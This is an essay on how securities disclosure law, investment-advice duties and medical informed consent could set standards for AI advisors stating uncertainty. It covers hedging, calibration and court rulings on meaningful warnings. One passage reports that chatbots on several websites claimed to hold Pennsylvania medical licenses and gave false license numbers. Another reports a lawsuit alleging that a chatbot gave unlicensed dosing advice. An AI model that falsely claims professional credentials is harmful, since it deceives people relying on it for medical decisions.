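# Securities and medical disclosure rules as models for how AI advisors should state uncertainty

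## What a hedge is and when it carries information

Companies that sell shares to the public, brokers who recommend investments and doctors who propose treatment all know more than the people who rely on them, and US law sets rules for how each must disclose risks. AI advisors create a similar gap in knowledge, but so far few rules govern how they express uncertainty. Here, an AI advisor is an AI system that answers people's questions about their own money or health in ways they may act on. Disclosure law is an obvious place to look for a model because lawyers have argued for decades over which warnings inform people and which merely protect the speaker. How well it fits depends partly on a distinction between kinds of warning that people tend to blur in everyday speech.

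Suppose a person who takes sertraline, a common antidepressant, asks an AI advisor whether they can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. The advisor might answer that a few days of ibuprofen will be fine and add, "I am an AI, not a doctor, and this is not medical advice." It might give the same answer and add, "Check with your pharmacist before combining them." Or it might answer, "Both drugs make stomach bleeding more likely, and taking them together raises the risk further. For a few days, in someone who has never had an ulcer, the added risk is probably small, but I'm less sure of that part."

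The sentence about not being a doctor is a disclaimer, a statement about the speaker's status or responsibility that does not vary with the claim. The advice to check with a pharmacist is a referral, which sends the person to a professional. "Probably" and "I'm less sure of that part" are hedges, which lower or qualify the confidence of a particular claim. Here they qualify the size of the added risk but not the claim about bleeding, so the person learns which part of the answer to check.

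The linguist George Lakoff used hedges in 1973 to challenge the view that every sentence is simply true or false, according to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how language models communicate risk, gives "somewhat" and "possibly" as typical examples. Researchers who test medical chatbots define hedging less consistently. The scoring scale in *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark for medical answers, treats two or three disclaimers as "moderate hedging". *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) draws the line more carefully, excluding advice to consult a physician from its count of disclaimers because such advice does not describe the model's own limits. Whether referrals count as disclaimers affects any statistic on the subject. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026),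 an audit of 35,055 answers about mental health care, 85% of the answers contained a referral and 11% a disclaimer.

### When a warning informs

A warning helps a reader spot a bad answer only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose an AI advisor gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. If every answer ends with the same disclaimer, each answer a reader sees still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the advisor instead hedges 70% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones, a hedged answer has about a 34% chance of being wrong, compared with about 4% for an unhedged one.

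| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 70 | 135 | 205 | 34% |
| Not hedged | 30 | 765 | 795 | 4% |
| All answers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A hedged answer is now about nine times as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one, although the advisor has become no more accurate. This result comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of hedging on wrong answers divided by the rate on right ones. Here it is 70% to 15%, or about 4.7. Before the reader sees a hedge, the odds of error are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives about 0.52 to 1, or a probability of 34%. A warning that appears on every answer, however sternly worded, has a ratio of exactly 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

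Someone who phones a pharmacist whenever the chance of error exceeds one in five would never phone under the blanket disclaimer, and would act on all 100 wrong answers. With the hedges, this person would phone 205 times and catch 70 of the errors, assuming the pharmacist gets it right. A more anxious person, who phones whenever the chance exceeds one in twenty, would phone all 1,000 times under the disclaimer. With the hedges, this second person could skip 795 of those calls, but would miss the 30 wrong answers among them.

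Those 30 are a drawback of selective hedging, because readers who learn to heed hedges also learn to trust statements without them. An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a rough sense of the size of this effect. When the experimenters hedged all the incorrect turns in a shared task and no others, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the hedges instead followed an estimate of the system's own uncertainty, which missed some errors, acceptance of the missed errors rose from 56% to 62%. This rise is small, but it is in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

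Real models hedge far less selectively than the invented advisor. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five publicly downloadable models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key reference missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When not prompted to express doubt, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a ratio of about 2.2. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%.

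So the hedges carried some information, but a reader who trusted the unhedged answers would still have been wrong 40% of the time. That figure is not an estimate of a leading AI advisor's error rate, because the questions were hard, half of them were deliberately incomplete, and the study included no proprietary models. The hedging rates are more useful. If an advisor hedged at those rates and was wrong 10% of the time overall, its error rate would be about 20% when it hedged and just under 9% when it did not, which is too small a difference to act on for most decisions.

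A blanket warning can inform readers in one way, by correcting their estimate of the base rate, the share of all answers that are wrong. If someone assumes that an AI advisor errs once in a hundred answers, but it really errs once in ten, they learn a good deal from a notice giving the true figure. The notice adds nothing on a second visit, and it never identifies which answers are wrong. "I am not a doctor" is a weaker version because it gives no rate, but it can also correct a false belief. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reported that chatbots on five websites claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licenses and supplied false license numbers when a reporter asked. A user who believed them would have learned something important from an honest disclaimer.

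### Calibration and boilerplate

An AI advisor is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of claims made at that confidence that prove correct. If it attaches "80% sure" to 500 claims and 400 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is useful but not sufficient. An advisor that is right nine times in ten and attaches "90% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its readers cannot tell which answers to doubt. Its stated confidence must also tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

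Most hedges are words, so checking their calibration requires measuring how much confidence people think they express. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes sample sentences that five people each rated for confidence from 0 to 100. A sentence with "If I recall correctly, it might have been" received ratings from 45 to 65, and one that began "I would say" received 55 to 70. A statement with no hedge received 70 to 85.

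"I would say" is close to calibrated for these raters, since 66% of the hedged answers in the table above are right. The unhedged answers are right 96% of the time, so readers like these five would trust them too little. Five raters and one sentence of each sort show very little about readers in general, but the method is simple enough to repeat at scale. Without such ratings, a researcher can test only whether accuracy falls as stated certainty falls. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that it did in two models, though one of them used no hedge word in 67% of its answers.

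Boilerplate is warning language so general that it would fit almost any speaker or answer. A sentence is probably boilerplate if it still reads naturally when moved to a different answer. Most disclaimers do, and referrals can become boilerplate too. In *Curbside Chatbots*, 95% of the answers to questions apparently written by a patient or caregiver contained a referral. If 10% of all the answers to these questions were wrong, a referral would be most informative if every wrong answer contained one. Even then, an answer with a referral would have a 10.5% chance of being wrong, half a point above the base rate.

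A referral is also useful because a pharmacist can look at the person's full list of medicines, but it does not help anyone decide whether this particular answer calls for a visit to the pharmacist. Hedges can become boilerplate too, as they would if an advisor put "this may not apply to you" after every claim.

### Three bodies of law and three kinds of rule

US securities law governs what companies and their executives tell investors. The people who rely on these statements are mostly strangers who buy and sell the company's shares on the open market. If a company misleads them about something important, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, can bring a case, and investors who lost money can sue. A company gets special protection for its forecasts when it properly warns of what could make them wrong.

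The rules on investment advice cover a closer relationship, in which a professional recommends something to a particular customer. *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation* (Caspi, Felber and Gillis) divides these professionals into two groups. Investment advisers, whom clients pay for advice, owe a fiduciary duty, which requires them to act in the client's best interest and take care that the advice suits the client's objectives, needs and tolerance for risk. Since 2020, broker-dealers, who buy and sell securities for customers and for themselves, have had to act in a retail customer's best interest whenever they recommend something. A professional who breaks these rules can face discipline from a regulator and claims from the customer.

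Informed consent is the medical counterpart. A doctor who proposes a treatment must tell the patient about its important risks and the alternatives before the patient agrees to it. The patient relies on the doctor and bears the physical consequences. If the doctor leaves out a risk the law required them to disclose, and the risk occurs, the patient may be able to recover damages even if the doctor carried out the treatment competently.

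These bodies of law use three kinds of rule, and a hedge has a different legal effect under each. A duty to disclose requires the speaker to pass on certain information, so staying silent is a breach. Informed consent works mainly this way. A safe harbor does not require anyone to warn, but it shields speakers from liability if they meet stated conditions, such as giving a warning in the required form. Securities law does this with forecasts. A quality standard applies to the advice or treatment itself. A broker who recommends an unsuitable investment does not make it suitable by describing its risks, and a signed consent form does not excuse a doctor who operates carelessly.

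In the ibuprofen example, a duty to disclose would require the AI advisor to mention the bleeding risk, which neither of the two short replies does. A safe harbor might protect a provider whose advisor hedged the claim that the added risk is small, if that claim turned out to be wrong, but not a provider whose advisor's only hedge was "I am not a doctor". Under a quality standard, the wording would matter less than whether "fine for a few days" was reasonable advice for this person and whether the advisor should first have asked about ulcers or blood thinners.

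Each kind of rule also gives the speaker a different reason to hedge. A safe harbor that accepted any warning would encourage providers to attach one to every answer, which would push the likelihood ratio back toward 1. A duty to disclose has a similar effect when the penalties for omission are heavy. A quality standard puts less pressure on providers to hedge every answer, but it requires a court or regulator to judge the substance of the advice.

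### Where general-purpose chatbots stand

Existing law usually does not clearly cover AI advisors. The Investment Advisers Act (GovInfo text) covers anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, on the value of securities or on buying and selling them. The law firm Debevoise notes in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) that a tool built to give investment advice could fall within that definition and trigger the duty to register. It is less clear whether the Act covers a general-purpose chatbot that also answers questions about recipes and homework.

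The Act excludes publishers only if their advice is impersonal, and a chatbot's advice is not impersonal when it has just read someone's income and savings. Another obstacle, according to Caspi and colleagues, is that there is no clearly identifiable person or company to hold liable for such a tool's advice. Andrew Lo, who directs MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering, grants that chatbots have the financial knowledge to replace human advisers. "What they don't have is that fiduciary duty," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*.

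Medical licensing law was written for human practitioners, and states and private plaintiffs are now testing whether it applies to chatbots. Pennsylvania sued the role-playing site Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that posed as licensed doctors. *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (CBS News, October 2026) describes a man's lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's chatbot broke California law by helping him choose medications and giving him dosing instructions.

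British regulators face the same gap. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that around 26% of people surveyed trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, and that few realize they would have no formal route to compensation. A plain disclaimer could usefully convey that fact about the speaker's responsibility. Mills recommended that the FCA review within three to six months how such tools fit the regulatory boundary, and then decide whether to amend its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary or change nothing. In October 2026 Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that the regulator would not press for new legislation (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, Professional Adviser, 2026). For now, anyone who wants a standard for how AI advisors should state uncertainty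 has to borrow one from rules that were not written for them.

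## The US safe harbor for forecasts and its test of a meaningful warning

Of the three bodies of law, securities law has the most explicit test for a good warning about the future. Congress wrote it in 1995 for companies that publish forecasts of their own sales and profits, and based it on a defense that judges had already developed. A company that passes owes nothing to investors who sue over a forecast, however wrong it turned out to be.

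### The "bespeaks caution" doctrine

The SEC once kept forecasts out of company filings because it considered them inherently misleading, according to Horwich's *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (2010). It changed its position in the 1970s and in 1979 adopted rules to protect forecasts that companies made in good faith and with a reasonable basis. The rules required no warning. They also gave companies little protection, because a judge could rarely assess an executive's good faith before discovery, the costly stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

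Judges meanwhile developed the bespeaks caution doctrine, a defense they could apply at the start of a case from the documents alone. Investors can sue only over material misstatements, and a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under the doctrine, a forecast with strong enough warnings is not material. The theory is that people read a forecast together with its warnings, so detailed warnings can cancel any false impression the forecast would give by itself.

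In 1993 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the doctrine to a suit by investors who had bought bonds in a Trump casino. They had sued over projections in the prospectus, the document that offered the bonds for sale. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit before trial, reasoning that no reasonable jury could find the projections misleading given the warnings.

The bondholders had also alleged that the sellers neither honestly nor reasonably believed the projections. The court found this irrelevant because it considered the effect on a reader, not the speaker's state of mind. The legal scholar Donald Langevoort, whom Horwich quotes, thought this defensible where the warnings were so specific and detailed that they weakened any remaining optimism. Other courts refused to protect forecasts that the speaker knew to be false, and the disagreement carried over into the statute.

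### What the 1995 Act covers

Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act to discourage weak investor lawsuits and encourage companies to publish forecasts. President Clinton vetoed it, partly because he thought the accompanying committee report weakened the bill's requirement for cautionary language, and Congress overrode the veto. In *Asher, Brian v. Baxter Int'l Inc*, the appeals judge Easterbrook (2004) described the Act's wording as a compromise between legislators who wanted no safe harbor and those who wanted one that required no warnings. The Act seems to have had little effect on disclosure. One study that Horwich cites found at most a modest increase in forecasts afterward.

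The safe harbor in section 78u-5 of Title 15 of the US Code (GovInfo) covers companies that file regular reports with the SEC, along with the officers, directors and employees who speak for them. It also covers outside reviewers whom a company hires and the underwriters who sell its securities, but underwriters are covered only for information that comes from the company. The safe harbor protects only against private lawsuits, so the SEC and federal prosecutors can still bring cases over the same forecast.

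A forward-looking statement can be a projection of revenue, earnings, dividends or another financial item. It can also be a statement of management's plans or of future economic performance, or an assumption behind any of these. Many sentences mix a forecast with a claim about the present, and the safe harbor covers only the forecast. The First Circuit gave the example of a company that says it has bought enough insurance to cover its likely liabilities. The estimate of those liabilities is a forecast, but if the company never bought the insurance, it has lied about a present fact and a warning will not protect it. An AI advisor that says "this fund has no fees and should gain 8% next year" has made a claim about the present and a forecast.

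Congress excluded several settings from the safe harbor, although the SEC can change the list by rule. It does not cover initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, or tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from their holders. It also does not cover statements by mutual funds and other investment companies, financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules, or companies that issue penny stocks. A company loses the safe harbor for three years after certain securities convictions or antifraud orders.

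Many of these exclusions cover situations where buyers have little independent information or the speaker has an unusually strong reason to exaggerate. Congress did not trust a written warning to make up for that. Companies can still try to use the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine in these situations. Horwich cites a case in which the court applied that doctrine to an offering prospectus and the Act to the same company's later statements. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's compliance guide, cautions that the defenses are not always interchangeable.

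### Three routes to protection

A company can protect a covered forecast by any one of three routes. The warning route requires the company to identify the statement as forward-looking and accompany it with "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors that could cause actual results to differ materially". The identification requirement is easy to meet. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the Second Circuit accepted the word "expected" together with a note elsewhere in the filing explaining that such words marked forecasts.

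The immateriality route protects a forecast that no reasonable investor would consider important. This includes what lawyers call puffery, such as a chief executive's remark that the future looks bright. Such a remark needs no warning because nobody should rely on it.

The actual-knowledge route protects the company unless the investor proves that an executive officer made or approved the forecast knowing it was false or misleading. Recklessness is enough for liability over a statement of current fact, but not over a forecast. A company can therefore publish a forecast with no warning and still win if the investor cannot prove that knowledge. The investor must also allege specific facts that strongly suggest such knowledge before getting access to the company's internal documents.

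The three routes give a company different reasons to write a good warning. A strong warning lets the company end a case early without arguing about what executives believed. But if there is little evidence that executives knew a forecast was false or misleading, a weak warning does the company little harm.

### The rule for spoken forecasts

An executive on a call with analysts cannot recite several pages of risks, so the Act lets the speaker give a short caution and point to a document. The speaker must tell listeners that the statement is a forecast, that actual results might differ materially, and that a specific, readily available document has more information about why. That document must contain a meaningful warning. Anything the company has filed with the SEC or distributed widely counts as readily available.

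This exception would matter mainly for AI advisors that speak, since a typed chat is already written. Suppose someone asks a voice assistant whether mortgage rates will fall by spring. It could answer, "I expect a small drop, but that's a forecast and it could be well off. I've put the main reasons in a note called 'Spring mortgage rates' in this chat." The note would have to name the factors that matter to this forecast, perhaps the next inflation figures and the central bank's response to them. A link to the provider's terms of service would meet the requirement to point to a document, but the document itself would be inadequate because terms of service don't cover the factors behind a particular forecast.

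Easterbrook's opinion in *Asher v. Baxter* shows how much the rule depends on the audience. Executives at Baxter, a maker of medical products, had given spoken forecasts without directing analysts to the written cautions. The Seventh Circuit excused this because none of the investors who sued had heard the executives speak. The investors argued that the optimism had reached them indirectly, by raising the share price. Easterbrook replied that if professional traders had factored the optimism into the price, they had factored in the cautions too.

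He added that an investor who had personally heard and relied on a forecast could have objected to the missing caution. A person who asks an AI advisor a question is in the same position. Analysts don't read the advisor's fine print and adjust the answer before the user gets it, so a caution can inform users only if they see it themselves.

### What makes a warning meaningful

The Act does not define "meaningful" or "important", so courts turn to the conference report, in which the members of both houses who settled the final text explained it. The report rules out boilerplate and calls for substantive information about factors that realistically could cause results to differ materially from the forecast. A company does not have to list every factor, and it keeps its protection even if it leaves out the one that makes the forecast wrong.

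The Eleventh Circuit protected a company on this basis in *Harris v. Ivax* (1999). Ivax had said it expected reserves for returned goods and unsold inventory to be well above those of a typical quarter. Later courts cite *Harris* for the rule that a warning need not name what actually goes wrong. The rule keeps courts from judging warnings by hindsight. If a forecaster warned in January of the three largest risks then visible, the warning was good even if a warehouse fire caused the shortfall in June.

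*Asher* was a harder case because the company's warnings stayed the same after its risks changed. Baxter had forecast revenue growth in the "low teens" for 2002, earnings growth in the "mid teens" and at least $500 million in cash flow. Its shares fell from $43 to $32 after it reported disappointing half-year results that July. The investors alleged that Baxter had repeated the forecast while knowing that its kidney-care division had missed internal budgets for years, that it had closed two plants that made low-cost dialysis products, and that a sterility failure had destroyed stock worth more than $10 million.

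Baxter's caution listed interest rates, economic conditions, competition, manufacturing capacity, new plant start-ups, patents, the actions of regulators and a named line of dialysis equipment, among many other things. Easterbrook did not call this boilerplate, because some of it was specific to Baxter. But he rejected Baxter's argument that mentioning its lines of business was enough, because any company could then list everything it does, say that problems might arise in any of it, and escape liability even with "a precipice" in sight.

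Secondary accounts disagree about what the court held. A 2007 article from the law firm Paul, Weiss reported that *Asher* required discovery unless the caution had named the risk that occurred. De Simone, Ingber and Creutz, in *High Court Should Review Ruling on Securities Fraud "Safe Harbor"*, emphasized instead that the court found it impossible to judge the caution from the pleadings, the papers that open a lawsuit. The opinion supports the second account much better. Easterbrook wrote that the problem was the lack of anything yet before the court to show whether Baxter had named the principal risks it faced at the time of the forecast, not the omission of what actually happened.

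The court's doubts grew because Baxter had closed plants and lost production without changing either its forecast or its caution. Easterbrook saw only a "possibility" that Baxter had left out important factors, and he allowed that the company might still win under the safe harbor after discovery. When the case returned to the court three years later, he described the earlier ruling as deciding only that the safe harbor did not justify summary dismissal. Horwich and other critics objected that even this narrow ruling defeats the purpose of the Act, because companies wanted protection from discovery as much as from damages.

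The point about unchanged wording is the closest securities law comes to the likelihood ratio. Readers cannot learn that a plant has closed from a caution that is worded the same before and after the closure. Unchanged wording is easy to check for, because it only requires comparing successive documents. Some cautions should stay the same, however, if the main risks have not changed.

Easterbrook also considered a more informative caution. Baxter could have said that growth might fall anywhere between 8% and 18%, or given the probability that it would be under 10%. He thought such figures would have helped investors, but he held that the Act requires a company to name what could go wrong, not to estimate how likely it is. He reasoned that detailed assumptions could help a company's rivals, that some events are hard to reduce to probabilities, and that a heavy burden might lead companies to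 stop publishing forecasts.

In *Slayton*, American Express won even though its warning was inadequate. In May 2001 the company reported that it had lost $182 million on high-yield bonds in the first quarter and said it expected substantially lower losses for the rest of the year. The filing warned of "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector". But earlier that month, managers had told the chief executive, Kenneth Chenault, that even supposedly safer investments built on such bonds were showing signs of trouble. When he asked how large the losses might be, one of them replied that they did not know enough to give a range. In July the company announced a charge of $826 million.

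The Second Circuit found the caution too vague to count as a meaningful warning. Even on a generous reading, it told investors little more than that the company would lose money on its bonds if the bonds did badly. The company had also used the same language since at least January, before it reported the first-quarter loss or learned of the new trouble. The judges agreed that a caution cannot be meaningful if it is misleading about existing facts. That principle bears on the current dispute over the toy maker Funko, in which a Washington Legal Foundation brief (WLF, 2026) argued that an appeals panel had misapplied the safe harbor.

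American Express won under the safe harbor's actual-knowledge provision. The judges called the question close but thought it more likely that executives had honestly expected smaller losses. Chenault was reportedly stunned by the July estimate, the company had ordered an investigation as soon as it learned of the problem, and the investors had suggested no motive for lying. So investors received an uninformative warning, and the company faced no penalty for writing it.

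Companies also have a reason to write longer cautions, because they do not know which factors a court will consider important. According to Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, the SEC chairman complained that legal teams compile exhaustive lists of generic hazards to invoke both the bespeaks caution doctrine and the Act. *Slayton* suggests that such a list may not work, but adding another item takes almost no effort.

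### Whether a good warning protects a lie

The Act joins its routes to the safe harbor with "or". Read literally, it protects an executive from private liability for a forecast they know is false, as long as a meaningful warning accompanies it. Horwich found that by January 2010 courts had split three ways on whether Congress meant this.

Several appeals courts read "or" literally, including the Eleventh Circuit in *Harris* and the Second Circuit in *Slayton*. The First Circuit did too, though it called the result surprising. A trial judge in Illinois asked whether Congress could have intended to immunize deliberate liars, and concluded from the text that it had. The Ninth Circuit suggested the opposite in a 2003 case involving America West, though the remark was not needed to decide the case. That same year, a California trial court tried to reconcile the two positions in *SeeBeyond*. It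 accepted that the two routes to protection are separate, but reasoned that a warning cannot be meaningful if it omits the reason the speaker knows the forecast is false.

The legislative history favors the literal reading. The conference report states that the warning route does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. Opponents in the Senate proposed an amendment to deny protection to anyone with actual knowledge that a statement was false, and the Senate set it aside by 50 votes to 48. Supporters insisted in debate that the Act was no license to lie, but this is hard to reconcile with the text they voted for. Horwich points out a further difficulty with *SeeBeyond*, which would let investors seek discovery about what executives knew even though the conference report rejects such discovery.

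How much this matters depends on how courts decide which factors are important. For example, a chief executive might forecast 12% growth while knowing that a customer who accounts for a fifth of sales is likely to leave.

If the caution lists currency movements and competition but omits this customer, a court following *Asher* could find that the caution missed a principal risk without asking what the executive believed. The company would then have to rely on the actual-knowledge route and would lose, because the executive did know. The *Slayton* court left this situation undecided because it doubted that it could tell which risks were major at the time without asking which ones the company knew about.

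A caution that the customer "may leave" fails if the customer has already left, because it misstates an existing fact.

The literal reading protects a liar most clearly when the customer's departure is likely but not yet settled. The company truthfully warns that its largest customer may leave, but doesn't disclose that it puts the chance at 80%. A reader who takes "may" to mean one chance in ten will still believe the 12% forecast. This gap exists because the Act requires the warning to name risk factors but not their probabilities. Requiring the company to disclose its own estimate would mostly close the gap, without a court having to examine anyone's honesty.

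### One market forecast, two warnings

Suppose a person with $40,000 to invest asks an AI advisor how a fund that tracks the US stock market will do over the next year. The advisor replies, "I expect a gain of about 8%," which would turn the $40,000 into about $43,200.

The Act almost certainly does not cover this answer. Congress wrote it for companies and the people who speak for them, and most of its definitions concern a company's own finances and plans. Even a listed company that provides an AI advisor would struggle to fit a forecast of the whole market into those definitions. But a legislature could copy the test, so the test is worth applying as though it covered AI advisors.

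The answer is a forecast, and "I expect" identifies it as one. It is also material, because the person asked for the number to decide what to do with their savings. The remaining questions are whether the forecast came with a meaningful warning and whether the advisor knew it was false.

Suppose the advisor adds, "Markets are unpredictable, returns are not guaranteed, and this is not financial advice." The last clause is a disclaimer and identifies no factor. The rest would fit any investment forecast, so the warning route fails for the same reason as in *Slayton*. Under the actual-knowledge route, however, the user would have to prove that an executive officer made or approved the forecast knowing it was false. No executive approves individual chat answers, so the provider would win almost every case, with or without the warning. Anyone who copies the Act for AI advisors would have to remove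 or rewrite the actual-knowledge route, or the warning test would hardly ever matter.

Suppose the advisor instead adds: "I'm assuming that company profits grow 8% and that share prices stay at about 22 times profits. I'm less sure of the second assumption. If prices fell to 18 times profits, you'd lose about 12% even with the same profit growth, and your $40,000 would become roughly $35,300." The arithmetic is 1.08 × 18/22, or about 0.884. This warning would probably pass because it names two factors that drive the forecast, identifies the weaker one and gives the size of the loss. If the market then fell because of a war that the advisor had not mentioned, *Harris* would still protect the provider.

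An advisor that kept giving the same warning after circumstances changed would have trouble under *Asher*. For example, inflation might jump in March and become the main threat to share prices, while in April the advisor still discusses only the ratio of prices to profits. A regulator could detect this by comparing the March and April answers. The question that *Slayton* left open might also be easier to handle. If the advisor retrieved a report of falling profits just before answering but didn't mention it, the provider's logs could show the retrieval, though not how much weight the model gave the report.

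Even with the specific warning, the user cannot tell whether a 12% loss is a remote possibility or a serious one. The advisor could add, "I'd put the chance of losing money over the year at about one in four." Easterbrook's worry about helping rivals applies only weakly here, because an AI advisor discussing the stock market has no factory problems or customer prices to conceal. His doubt about whether some events can be reduced to probabilities still applies, as does the risk that a burdensome rule would lead providers to block such questions.

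A stated probability would also let a regulator test calibration by checking whether about a quarter of the forecasts that gave a 25% chance of loss ended in losses. The regulator would need forecasts for many periods and markets, because a thousand forecasts for the same fund over the same year would all share one outcome.

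## Warnings that mislead: risks that have already occurred and opinions without a basis

Some warnings leave readers worse informed than silence would, such as a warning that a customer "may leave" when the customer has already left. Lawyers call this a half-truth, an accurate statement that omits a fact that would change how readers understand it. US securities rules forbid half-truths as well as lies.

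The Justice Department gave examples of misleading warnings in a 2024 brief to the Supreme Court. Just after a wave of burglaries in a neighborhood, a real estate agent tells a buyer that a rise in crime could lower a house's value. A week after being arrested, someone says they could lose their job if they were ever arrested. Both statements are true but misleading. But an organizer who says that rain would cancel next month's concert doesn't mislead anyone by leaving out that it rained yesterday.

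A warning that an event might happen can be a half-truth if the event has already happened. It is one if a reasonable person would infer from the warning that the event had not happened, and would think it important to know that it had. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate the main antifraud rule by leaving something out unless the omission makes something it did say misleading.

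### Funko's warehouse

Funko sells vinyl figurines of film and television characters. In 2019 it accumulated 10 to 12 million that it could not sell and wrote off $16.8 million to dispose of them. In its annual report of March 2022, Funko included inventory among its risk factors, the part of a US company's filings that describes what could harm its business. It warned that if sales fell short of forecasts, "we could have excess inventory", and gave the 2019 loss as an example. It repeated the warning with few changes in its May, August and November filings.

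According to investors who later sued, Funko already had far too much inventory for most of that period. It opened a warehouse in Arizona in April with only 12 of 84 planned loading bays working. By the end of May the racks were full, and a manager estimated that half the stock sent from the company's older warehouses was in the wrong place. Over the summer, 300 to 500 containers of goods sat in the parking lot, and by August the warehouse was 50 days behind on orders. Funko's shares fell 59% the day after it reported its third-quarter results in November.

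The trial judge dismissed the suit, partly because he considered the risk factors forecasts protected by the safe harbor. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that part of the decision. Judge Mendoza (2026), in *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc*, reasoned that a warning about a possible danger implies that the danger has not yet arrived. If that implication is false, the company has misstated a current fact, and the safe harbor for forecasts does not apply. Funko's warning was more misleading because it mentioned 2019, which implied that 2022 was different.

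The panel accepted Funko's warning that delays in replacing its inventory software could hurt the business, because no delay had occurred when Funko first gave the warning in May, and the August filing disclosed the delay that had since occurred. But the panel found a warning that the existing software might fail potentially misleading, because workers were already tracking stock with spreadsheets and handwritten notes. It dismissed the claim over the chief financial officer's description of the inventory as "generally high quality", which it considered puffery.

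It is hard to follow why the panel included the March filing among the misleading ones, since nearly every problem the panel listed began in April or later. The investors still have to prove their allegations, including that executives intended to mislead or were deliberately reckless.

Funko asked for a rehearing, and the court refused on September 2, 2026. The judges added two sentences to the opinion to stress that the harms themselves had already happened when Funko described them as possibilities. The case now returns to the trial court.

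### Whether the ruling empties the safe harbor

Lyle Roberts, a securities defense lawyer who helped prepare the Washington Legal Foundation's brief supporting Funko, set out the main objection in a commentary that the foundation republished in February 2026. Courts have long accepted that anyone who makes a forecast implies that they know of no undisclosed fact that seriously undermines it. Investors who sue over a forecast nearly always allege that the company hid such a fact. Roberts argues that if hiding it turns the forecast into a statement about the present, almost every suit can avoid the safe harbor.

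For example, a company might forecast 12% growth while its main factory is failing. On Roberts's reading of *Funko*, investors could argue that the forecast implied the factory was sound. They would then have to prove only deliberate recklessness, not actual knowledge.

The best reply comes from another part of the same opinion. In September 2022 the chief financial officer told investors that Funko would need more distribution capacity "down the road", but not within about the next 12 months. The investors alleged that the Arizona warehouse was already far over capacity and that Funko rented more space two weeks later. Roberts describes this kind of undisclosed fact, yet Mendoza still treated the statement as a forecast and applied the safe harbor, because the investors had not adequately alleged that the officer knew it would prove false.

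The ruling therefore seems to cover warnings but not ordinary forecasts. "If we accumulate excess stock, profits could suffer" suggests that the company has no excess stock yet, while "We expect 12% growth" suggests only that the speaker has no strong reason to doubt the figure. The distinction may be hard to apply, since a lawyer can turn many forecasts into warnings by adding an "if", but the safe harbor still protects many statements. Roberts is right that the ruling makes it easier to sue over risk factors. That seems reasonable, because Congress offered protection to companies that warn investors properly, and a warning that hides the fact that the risk has already occurred misleads them.

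### Alphabet, Facebook and the courts that disagree

The panel relied on two earlier Ninth Circuit cases. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users over three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors warned that privacy concerns could damage its reputation. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over that statement (*In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*). Alphabet pointed out that it had already fixed the flaw, but the court said that three years of exposure still showed serious problems with Google's security.

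Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data taken from more than 30 million Facebook users, most of whom had not consented. Facebook knew by the end of 2015 that the firm had broken Facebook's rules. Yet in its February 2017 annual report, Facebook warned that improper access to user data "could" harm the business. Judge McKeown (2023) held in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* that this warning could mislead investors even if Facebook did not yet know how badly its reputation would suffer.

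Judge Bumatay dissented because the investors had not alleged that Facebook knew the breach would cause immediate harm to its business. The judges disagreed because most risk factors describe both an event and the damage it might cause. Bumatay would have required the damage to be under way or about to begin, while the majority required only that the event had happened. The majority's view fits the real estate example better, since a buyer would want to know about the burglaries before house prices fell. *Funko* was an easier case because, according to the investors, both the event and the damage had occurred.

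The Supreme Court heard argument in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) but dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding the question, and the lower courts remain divided. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the fast-food company had warned of possible food safety problems while allegedly knowing that eight batches of its chicken in China had tested positive for drug residues. The Sixth Circuit said that a reasonable investor would be unlikely to infer anything about current operations from a risk factor. It also thought the eight results were too minor to matter.

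According to Ervine's *A Disclaimer for Your Risk Factors* (2026), the Sixth Circuit took the same view in the more recent *Newtyn Partners* case. The company had warned about losing any of its ten largest clients but had not mentioned that some were thinking of leaving. Those clients had not left, so the Ninth Circuit might have reached the same result for a different reason.

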